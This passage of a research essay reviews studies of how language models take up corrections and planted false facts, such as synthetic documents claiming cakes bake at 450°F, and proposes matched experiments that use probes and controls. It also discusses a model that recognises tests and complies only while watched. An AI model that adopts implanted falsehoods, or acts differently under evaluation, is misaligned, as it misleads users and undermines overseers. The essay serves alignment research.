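For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Then they tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it defended the claim when another model argued against it for four turns.

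The method worked well for plausible claims, which models relied on in new tasks and usually kept through the debate. Models held much less firmly to claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on this claim used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

This experiment measures the effect of the prior most directly. Before training, the researchers recorded how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. For most of their measures, that probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in how fully the model adopted the 24 claims. The result fits the insensitivity reading, which predicts that a strong prior weakens a correction. It also fits the inference reading, because a sensible reader would doubt a document claiming that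 gravity follows an inverse-cube law more than one making a false claim about cake.

The models hardly considered who made a claim, although a sensible reader would. Crediting the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference. The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version pointed out which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in the claims that contradicted basic knowledge but had little or no effect on the others. When asked, the models could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy, but they learned the claims anyway.

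The shorter warning is an awkward test of intent because it states that the supervisor wants the model to believe the claim, so a model that wanted to please its supervisor might reasonably comply. But the longer warning identified specific errors, and the models still adopted many of them, behaving like imitators when the claims were plausible.

An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. When the researchers trained the model on conversations that each began with an instruction to act as if the false claims were true, the model no longer believed the claims once they removed the instruction. Slocum and colleagues think the model learned to play a role without changing its ordinary beliefs, much as in inoculation prompting.

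The researchers implanted six of the false claims in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and in each family the larger models believed them at least as much as the smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, was especially receptive. So although a strong prior about a particular fact makes a model's belief about it harder to change, greater general ability doesn't seem to make a model harder to correct by this method.

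Models usually began to adopt a claim only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens, and the least plausible claims needed the most. A handful of examples with corrected labels would be a far weaker signal, so we can infer little about their effect from evidence that documents can change a model's beliefs.

### False facts in the prompt

Stating a fact in the prompt is much easier for a supervisor than training the model on documents. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each false claim and used the most effective one. The prompted model often applied the claim in related tasks, but was much more likely to abandon it when challenged than a model trained on documents.

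Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to believe false facts stated in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated before it in a special tag. Then they put new facts in the tag and asked the model about them. They counted an answer as belief if it followed the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

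The 9% understates how often the original model followed the prompt, because an answer that begins "according to the provided facts" counts as a failure. In a smaller test, the original model followed the fact in the prompt in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of all answers did so without mentioning the prompt. Most supervisors wouldn't care whether a model said where a correction came from, so the 30% is closer to how often the model accepts corrections.

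Even after training, the model had more trouble with claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as New York City being the capital of Canada. When a user told it twice that reliable sources disagreed, it was also less likely to keep its answer than a model trained on documents about a single fact.

Symbol tuning and this method both make models more willing to set their priors aside, but neither teaches them when to do so. Sutradhar and Roger intend this method for research, such as testing how a model behaves when it believes something false, not for deployed models.

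### Good and bad advice from a weak critic

A test of how a model handles corrections should also include bad ones. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared helpful and misleading advice from the same supervisor. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 answered a question, a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. The critic was too weak to solve many of the problems, but it might still notice a missing condition.

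The researchers then tested how much a critique's quality mattered by reusing single critiques. They chose a "best" critique that had earlier led Phi-4 to turn a wrong answer into a right one, and a "worst" critique that had done the reverse, wherever such critiques existed. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was right on GPQA and on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check.

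| Advice to Phi-4 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 74.75% | 72.33% |
| A new critique of each answer | 77.27% | 84.64% |
| Best critique, reused | 80.30% | 85.98% |
| Random critique, reused | 72.22% | 83.01% |
| Worst critique, reused | 68.18% | 81.58% |

On GPQA, the best critique raised Phi-4's score by 5.6 points and the worst lowered it by 6.6. Phi-4 was about as easy to mislead as to help, and it accepted bad advice on questions it could often answer correctly alone. A student that could tell errors from corrections would have gained from the best critique without losing much from the worst, and a student that followed only what it already believed would hardly have changed.

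Even with the worst critique, Phi-4 did much better on IFEval than it had without advice, probably because a second draft helps with this kind of task whatever the critic says. Rereading the instructions may be enough to notice one that the first draft missed. The researchers didn't test Phi-4 with a second draft and no critique, so we can't tell how much the critic contributed.

The comparison also exaggerates the difference between typical good and bad advice, because the researchers chose the best and worst critiques by their results. It counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right, which hides how often Phi-4 changed a correct answer. To calculate Phi-4's error adoption rate and correction uptake rate, we would need the outcome of each revision and Phi-4's confidence beforehand.

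Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to answer as they would after good advice, so that they would no longer need the critic. To exclude bad critiques, they kept only those that passed a separate check for usefulness and led to a correct answer. Average accuracy on a set of GPQA questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training but fell back to 39.3% by the end. Much of the filtering depended on the answer key, so if a critic proposed a new convention that the key didn't yet include, this procedure would discard the advice as misleading.

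### Recovering from a wrong first step

Developers can also train a model to distrust what it reads. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, gave Qwen3-4B competition problems with a first solution step that contained one mistake, and the model had to continue from that step. One such step gives each angle of a regular n-sided polygon as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n. For a seven-sided polygon, the false formula gives 252 degrees, which is impossible, so a model that checked the step could have caught the mistake.

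The researchers trained the model with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. One version trained only on ordinary problems, and others also trained on problems that began with a flawed step. The researchers then tested each version on 100 problems of each kind.

| Training | Ordinary problems solved | Problems with a flawed first step solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Ordinary problems only | 41% | 19% |
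| With calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| With reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| With both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

The best version of the model solved five more of the flawed problems than the version trained only on ordinary problems. With so few problems, that difference could easily be chance, and the researchers acknowledge that the error bars overlap. The harm from the flawed step is much clearer. Ordinary training raised accuracy on ordinary problems by ten points but did not raise it on problems that began with a mistake.

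The test never gave the model a correct first step that it would have rejected. A model that had learned to check each step could do better on flawed problems, but so could one that had learned to ignore any steps before its own. Only the model that checks would follow a correct but surprising step, such as one that introduces an unfamiliar rounding rule. The study therefore measures recovery from errors but can't show whether that recovery makes the model harder to correct.

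### Stubborn in one setting, pliable in another

The same model can resist one kind of signal and give way to another, so a single experiment would probably give a misleading picture of how readily it accepts correction. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B still fell short of what accurate feedback should have allowed after ten rounds. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the same model learned plausible falsehoods from documents that opened with a warning.

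Qwen3-4B was also less affected by reasoning errors in its training data than by errors in its context. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, training the base version on thousands of solutions with wrong answers improved it almost as much as training it on solutions with right ones. In Amjith and colleagues' tests, a single wrong line at the start of a solution spoiled many of the model's answers. The errors in the training data could partly cancel out, whereas the wrong line was part of the problem the model was working on.

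The error adoption rate and the correction uptake rate both depend on whether the supervisor's signal arrives through training or in the prompt, how often the supervisor repeats it, and how confident the model is about the particular question. A low error adoption rate in one setting therefore does not reliably predict either rate in another.

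## Which experiments would tell the two readings apart?

To tell the two readings apart, researchers need to measure the same student's error adoption rate and correction uptake rate on the same questions and in the same setting. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) does part of this by scoring audio language models, which answer questions about recordings, on how easily a user can mislead them and how readily they accept a correction. On one test with spoken instructions and the challenge "Are you sure?", Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct scored 83.33 for being misled and 15.62 for accepting correction.

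A student that could recognise a good challenge should show the opposite pattern. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because correcting a wrong answer presumably requires finding the right one, while a student can abandon a right answer just by changing its mind. The study also uses only prompts, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from such signals in training.

### Two training sets with the same answers

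The following design is a proposal, though published studies have already run several parts of it. It uses two training sets in which the supervisor gives exactly the same answers. A surprising answer is a slip in one set and a deliberate correction in the other, and the sets differ only in the evidence of the supervisor's intent.

Suppose the supervisor rounds 2.5 to 2 and 3.5 to 4. The supervisor may be rounding half to even, or may be rounding half up and have made a mistake on 2.5. The experiment has four steps.

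1. Before training, ask the student each test question many times to measure its prior.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the student on the answers with evidence of a slip, and another copy on the same answers with evidence of a deliberate correction.
3. Remove that evidence and ask both copies new questions in fresh conversations.
4. Count how often each copy follows the rule behind the surprising answer.

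The new questions should include 6.5 and 7.5, because the answers show what the student took from its training.

| What the student learned | 2.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it still rounds half up) | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| The single answer for 2.5 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| To round every tie down | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| To round half to even | 2 | 6 | 8 |

A student that has learned the convention should apply it to 6.5 and answer 6. The training data include 3.5 because rounding every tie down would otherwise fit them just as well.

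The answer to every test question should depend on a convention the supervisor chooses, so that knowing the facts isn't enough to answer it. Suitable questions include whether a hyphenated word counts as one word or two, and whether the runner behind two joint winners comes second or third. Newly written questions would also rule out memorized answers, as Wu and colleagues' generated arithmetic problems did.

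A strong student will have seen rounding half to even during pretraining, so the experiment should also include rarer rules. One such rule is rounding ties to the odd number, which turns 3.5 into 3. A student that adopts only the well-known conventions may just be recognising them.

### Notes, consistency and the supervisor's record

The most direct evidence of the supervisor's intent is a note in the training prompt. For a slip, the note could read "The program that produced these answers had the wrong rounding setting," and for a correction, "We chose this program's rounding setting on purpose, and all later work should match it."

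Neither note states the rule, so the student has to learn it from the answers. The second note mentions later work because a student that thought the convention applied only to the current conversation would be right to drop it in a new one. Blaming a program also explains how the same mistake could recur. Some programming languages round half to even by default, so a supervisor who wanted to round half up could produce a thousand such answers by accident.

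The two notes should make the surprising answer equally likely before training. Work on inoculation prompting suggests that a model learns less from an answer its prompt has led it to expect. Suppose the correction note raises the probability of the answer "2" to 50%, while the slip note leaves it at 1%. Training then pushes towards that answer with a strength of 0.50 after the correction note and 0.99 after the slip note, so the student might adopt more slips than corrections even though it understood both notes. Researchers can measure these probabilities in advance and choose pairs of notes for which they are equal.

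The warnings Slocum and colleagues put on their false documents resemble a slip note. The researchers didn't run the matching condition, with a note stating that the supervisor endorses the same claims and wants the model to use them.

Consistency across items is a second kind of evidence. Researchers could keep 2.5 → 2 in both sets and change the ties around it, so that 4.5 becomes 4 in one set and 5 in the other. The answer for 2.5 would then look like part of a rule in the first set and an isolated slip in the second. On its own, this is a poor test of whether the student infers intent, because ordinary training picks up repeated patterns and averages out isolated answers anyway. It becomes informative when combined with notes showing that a thousand consistent answers all came from a program with the wrong setting, because a student that infers intent should disregard all of them.

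The supervisor's record could also reveal intent. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that a source's record can affect what a model later learns from it. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about famous people, with a random string in place of each name. Other lines paired each string with a person's name, and each of these lines began with one of two meaningless tags. Lines with the first tag agreed with the answers, and lines with the second contradicted them.

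Next they trained the model on new lines about other people, using both tags. This time the data contained no questions, so nothing rewarded the model for preferring either source. It still answered later questions about a person better when the line about them had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with model size.

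When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind a string, it did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. They can't explain this result, and it leaves some doubt about whether the model had learned to trust one source or mainly to distrust another.

The random strings had no earlier meaning, so the model had no prior to give up, and the tags tracked accuracy, not intent. Researchers could adapt the method by creating two supervisors who give surprising answers equally often. One has usually withdrawn them as mistakes, and the other has usually confirmed them. Both then round 2.5 to 2 without comment.

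### The two rates and their uncertainty

Each copy of the student yields one rate:

error adoption rate = slips the student follows ÷ slips tested

correction uptake rate = corrections the student follows ÷ corrections tested

Subtracting the first rate from the second shows how much the evidence of intent changed what the student learned. The table gives invented results for three students, with 100 items in each condition.

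| Student | Error adoption rate | Correction uptake rate | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its prior | 8% | 11% | 3 points | ±8 points |
| Infers intent | 8% | 83% | 75 points | ±9 points |
| Imitates | 90% | 92% | 2 points | ±8 points |

Counting only errors would make the first two students look equally robust. The difference alone isn't enough either, because it is nearly the same for the student that follows its prior and the one that imitates.

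For rates p and q, each measured on n items, the margin is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

With rates of 8% and 11% and 100 items per condition, this is 1.96 × √(0.000736 + 0.000979), or about 0.08. The first student's true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 11 points, so its notes may have had no effect. Researchers would need about 1,500 items per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference between these rates, but far fewer to detect the 75-point difference.

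The formula assumes that the items are independent. A hundred questions about rounding ties would not be independent, because a student that learned the rule would get nearly all of them right and one that didn't would get almost none. Each item should therefore be a separate convention, scored on a few questions of its own. Results also vary between training runs, as they did in Dubiński and colleagues' tests of a hidden persona. Repeating the whole procedure with several training runs would show how much of a difference is due to this variation.

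### Controls

| Control | Explanation it would exclude |
|---|---|
| No supervision | The student would have given the surprising answer anyway |
| Scrambled content: the same notes with their words shuffled | Any extra text in the prompt has the same effect |
| Clean labels: many consistent examples of the convention, with no slips | The student can't learn the convention from this kind of example |
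| Conventions on which the student has a weak prior | The student ignores notes of this kind on every topic |

If the untrained student already rounds 6.5 to 6 in 7% of its answers, an error adoption rate of 8% is hardly evidence that it adopted anything. Researchers should report both rates next to this baseline. They should also train one copy with no note. Suppose the student follows 83% of the marked corrections and 80% of the unmarked answers, but only 8% of the marked slips. It would then be treating answers as deliberate by default, and the slip note would account for nearly all of the gap between 83% and 8%.

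A result from *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the clean-label control matters. The researchers trained Llama, Phi and Qwen models to imitate either a learner with one misconception or a tutor who knows several. When the training examples left out the worked steps, misconception acquisition stayed below 30%, even for learner models trained on 1,600 examples. In the matched design, a student trained this way would look insensitive to intent, but the cause might be that answers without worked steps contain too little information about the rule.

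The test should include ordinary questions, such as rounding 2.7, because a correction can spread further than its supervisor wants. With worked steps, the tutor models learned the misconceptions and still solved problems correctly at least as often as before, with accuracy rising from 93% to 98%. But learning a single misconception made the other models worse at solving problems correctly.

The weak-prior control helps show why a student fails. A student that distinguishes slips from corrections on unfamiliar conventions but ignores both on familiar ones can evidently use the notes, so its prior must be interfering on the familiar ones. If the student treats slips and corrections alike even when it has no prior preference, it isn't using the notes, and the result is little evidence about stubbornness.

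### "Woops!" and "There!"

Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello ran a similar experiment with infants in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (1998). Twenty infants watched an adult make something interesting happen by performing two-step actions on objects. The adult said "There!" to mark some actions as intentional and "Woops!" to mark others as accidental. When the infants then had a turn to produce the result themselves, they copied almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones.

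Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, studied failed attempts without verbal cues. Forty 18-month-old infants each received five unfamiliar objects, one at a time. One group first watched an adult complete an action with each object, such as pulling a small dumbbell apart. Another group watched the adult try and fail three times, for example because a hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell. The adult did not express disappointment in words or facial expressions.

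| What the infants saw | Trials in which they completed the action |
|---|---|
| The completed action | 76% |
| Three failed attempts | 80% |
| An adult handling the object with no such aim | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

The infants who saw only failures did what the adult had been trying to do about as often as those who saw it done. This resembles weak-to-strong generalization, since the learners did better than any demonstration they saw. But when the adult handled the objects with no apparent goal, nine of the ten infants of the same age who watched also copied at least one of the movements.

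In a second experiment, Meltzoff showed 60 infants either a person whose hands slipped off the dumbbell or a mechanical device whose pincers slipped off it in the same way. After watching the person, 60% of the infants pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% after watching the device.

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, objected that the infants might have been learning about the objects rather than the adult's intention. They repeated the first experiment with 40 infants and added a group that saw each object only before and after the action, while a screen hid what the adult did. These infants completed the action in 48% of trials, compared with 54% after failed attempts and 25% after aimless handling. In another experiment, infants did about as well when they had only seen the relevant parts of the objects close together. Infants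 may therefore put the beads in the cup because they have noticed that the beads fit, without working out what the adult wanted.

With ten infants in each group, this doesn't refute Meltzoff. The before-and-after group didn't differ significantly from the aimless-handling group either. But the objection also applies to language models. A student model may give the intended answer because its prior favours it, much as an infant may put the beads in the cup because that is what cups are for.

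Carpenter and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection, because the infants could copy either kind of action. But "Woops!" might discourage copying even if the infant infers nothing about intentions from it.

Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues (2013), in *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation*, tried to separate cue from intent by testing the same 37 infants with two different cues. At 13 months, the infants watched an adult make a toy animal hop across a board. Sometimes it ended in a house or on a tower, and sometimes at the same spot with nothing there. An infant that understood the goal should copy the destination in the first case and the hopping in the second. At 14 months, the adult marked actions with two Greek words the infants didn't know, using a falling tone for intentional actions and a rising tone for accidents. The researchers swapped the words between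 infants so that neither word by itself could indicate whether an action was intentional.

Infants who copied selectively in the first task tended to do so in the second (r = 0.46). This would be surprising if infants responded to each cue only through a separate mechanism. However, the 14-month-olds as a group copied accidental actions nearly as often as intentional ones, and a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between infants. Sakkalou and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found no relation between a vocal task like theirs and Meltzoff's failed-attempts task.

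### A cue or an intention?

A language model could pass the matched test without representing anybody's purpose, which is how a sceptic would explain the infants' behaviour. If answers near the word "wrong" were usually useless in its earlier training, it might learn less from them for that reason alone. This worry is realistic because models fine-tuned by Dubiński and colleagues responded to familiar wording even in instructions that reversed its meaning.

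Some of the notes should therefore use wording that conflicts with their meaning. "This is not a typing error" contains the vocabulary of a slip but means the supervisor stands by the answer, while "We deliberately left this wrong answer in the file" contains the vocabulary of intent but means the answer is wrong. Evidence without any such words would be better still. The training text could show a colleague asking about the 2, and the supervisor checking it and sending the invoice with the 2 unchanged. In the slip version, the supervisor would send a new invoice after checking.

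Researchers could also borrow Sakkalou and colleagues' method of comparing unlike cues. They would measure the difference between the two rates across many models, separately for notes, the invoice scene and the supervisor's record. If the models that respond to one cue also respond to the others, a common ability is the more natural explanation. General competence could produce the same correlation, though, so the comparison would need to control for it, perhaps by using models with similar scores on ordinary reading tests.

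The cleanest test would use invented tags, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did. Researchers could teach a model that one made-up word means "as intended" and another means "by accident", and swap the meanings in half of the runs. They would teach the words only through stories about cooking or football, then use them to label the rounding answers. A model that had only linked a word to certain behaviour in those stories would probably not apply it to arithmetic.

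### What each reading predicts

The readings differ most clearly in how the two rates should change together.

| What the researchers increase | Inference reading | Insensitivity reading |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the prior | The student needs clearer evidence, but a plain correction still works | Both rates fall together |
| Number of examples | Correction uptake rises early, and error adoption stays low | Both rates stay low, then rise together if repetition overcomes the prior |
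| Size of the model | The difference between the rates grows | The difference stays near zero, and both rates fall where the larger model is more confident |

To vary the prior, researchers could sort conventions by how often the untrained student prefers one answer, say 60%, 90% or 99.9% of the time. Slocum and colleagues did this for facts. Their claims ranged from events after the model's training data ended, through subtle technical falsehoods such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane, to gravity following an inverse cube law. Their results can't separate the two readings, because they come only from claims that the researchers wanted the models to believe.

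We can measure a note's effect by counting how many examples a student needs before it follows a convention half the time. Suppose it needs 20 examples when they are marked as corrections but 2,000 when they are marked as slips. The evidence of intent has then changed the number needed by a factor of 100. Under the insensitivity reading, the two numbers should be about equal. This measure can detect a difference even if the student eventually adopts every convention, when its final rates would be the same for both notes.

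Researchers should also vary when the correction arrives. They could give it before the supervisor has made any mistakes, much as Milli and colleagues use early orders to check a robot's model. If the student rejects even this early correction, the reason can't be distrust learned from the supervisor's earlier mistakes.

Size is the hardest of the three to interpret because larger models know more conventions, hold some of them more confidently and read notes better. Comparing models on items where their priors are equally strong would remove the difference in confidence. If the gap between the rates were then wider in the larger model, that would be fairly good evidence that it makes more use of what the supervisor meant.

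### Never registered, or registered and overridden?

A student that keeps answering 7 for 6.5 may have learned nothing from the correction, or it may have learned the rule but kept answering from habit. The simplest first test is to look at the probabilities behind the answer. If the student's odds in favour of 7 have dropped from 99:1 to 4:1, it will still answer 7 most of the time, but the correction has clearly had an effect.

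Researchers can also ask a model about the rule directly, because models sometimes recognise an error without acting on it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) compares how eight models handle false claims presented alone and within routine tasks. Putting the claim in a task suppressed 19.3% to 89.6% of corrections. Models that corrected 99.0% of the false claims in isolation could still fail to make 31.0% of those corrections when the claims appeared in a task.

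*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a second model continued 85 wrong solutions by a first model from various points. As the second model was given more of the wrong solution, its share of correct answers fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that repeated the first model's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. Yet when the second model marked errors in the solutions, between 73% and 81% of its marks were valid, whether or not it could usually recover from that point. It may have missed many errors, since this only measures how often its marks were right, but the result is good evidence that a model can see a mistake and still follow it.

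A model's self-report may differ from what drives its answers, so it is worth measuring the model's internal activity too. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from that activity. For the matched design, one probe would distinguish deliberate statements from accidental ones while the student reads its training data, and another would detect the half-to-even rule while the student answers a test question.

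| First probe detects the note's meaning | Second probe detects the rule | Answer for 6.5 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7 | Never registered the correction |
| Yes | No | 7 | Registered it but didn't learn the rule |
| Yes | Yes | 7 | Learned the rule but overrode it |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | Followed the correction |

A strong student knew about rounding half to even before the experiment, so the second probe should show more activity in the copy given the correction than in the copy given the slip.

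Published attempts show that probes can easily mislead. *Knowing but Not Correcting* compares a model's internal activity on 134 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model corrected a false claim in response to one prompt and complied with a task containing the claim in response to the other. The activity in the two cases was similar in the model's early layers and differed most in the middle ones. But the prompts in each pair also differed in wording, which could have produced much of the difference in activity. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements would avoid this problem.

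Slocum and colleagues trained their probes on unrelated statements. After the model learned a plausible false fact from documents, the probe classified the false version as true and the correct version as false. The result was much the same when a prompt supplied the false fact, although the prompted model often dropped the claim when challenged. A stricter probe, trained to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, picked out most of the false facts but not the most plausible ones. The researchers caution that this probe may have detected quirks of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

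A probe that finds nothing can also be informative. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to predict, from the model's activity during a test question, which tag had introduced the person the question was about. In their standard set-up they couldn't, although the tag had affected how well the model answered. So the model probably wasn't looking up the source when it answered, and the tag must have mattered earlier, while the model was learning. But the probe succeeded when they put the random string before the tag in the training lines, so a null result can depend on something as minor as word order.

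To show that an old habit overrides the rule, researchers would have to alter the student's internal activity. They could strengthen the activity that represents the rule, or weaken the activity behind the habit, and see whether the answer changes from 7 to 6. Anthropic's analysis of answer thrashing, which traced a wrong answer to a memorized response competing with a correct calculation, suggests that such conflicts can be detected in at least some large models. An easier test is to train the student further. A student that has learned the rule but overrides it should need fewer new examples to start following it than a student that never learned it.

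### What the experiments would leave open

A student might accept a correction about rounding but resist one about its own conduct. Conventions make good test items because little depends on them, but for the same reason they are poor substitutes for the corrections that matter most. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their work, which covers isolated facts but not values or larger systems of belief. Researchers could partly address this gap by adding conventions about behaviour, such as whether an agent may delete stale files, with the same matched notes. Failure on these would be more worrying than failure on rounding, and a student that succeeds on rounding could still fail on them.

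The experiment also requires researchers to decide in advance what the supervisor meant, which is hard when the supervisor sincerely believes something false. Even for ordinary slips, Li and Cai's result means that a developer can't recover the intended answers just by collecting more labels from the same supervisor, and would need some trusted labels. A student with excellent rates in the matched test has shown that it uses clear evidence of intent, but the test doesn't establish how it behaves when that evidence is poor.

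The student might also recognise the test. A training set full of notes about deliberate and accidental answers is unlike ordinary data, and a strong model may well notice. GLM-5.3 has already reasoned about its training unprompted. A model that correctly inferred that researchers wanted it to distinguish deliberate answers from accidental ones, and expected a reward for doing so, could follow every marked correction in the experiment and still disregard the supervisor's intent by ignoring corrections elsewhere.

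Researchers can make this less likely by hiding the evidence in realistic material, such as bug reports and invoices, and by testing the student months later during normal work. They can search its reasoning traces for remarks about being tested and compare the two rates with and without such remarks. They can also tell one copy that it is being tested and another that it is in ordinary use, and see whether the rates differ. If they do, the lower correction uptake rate is probably the better guide to deployment. If they don't, the student may still have recognised both situations as tests without saying so in its reasoning trace.
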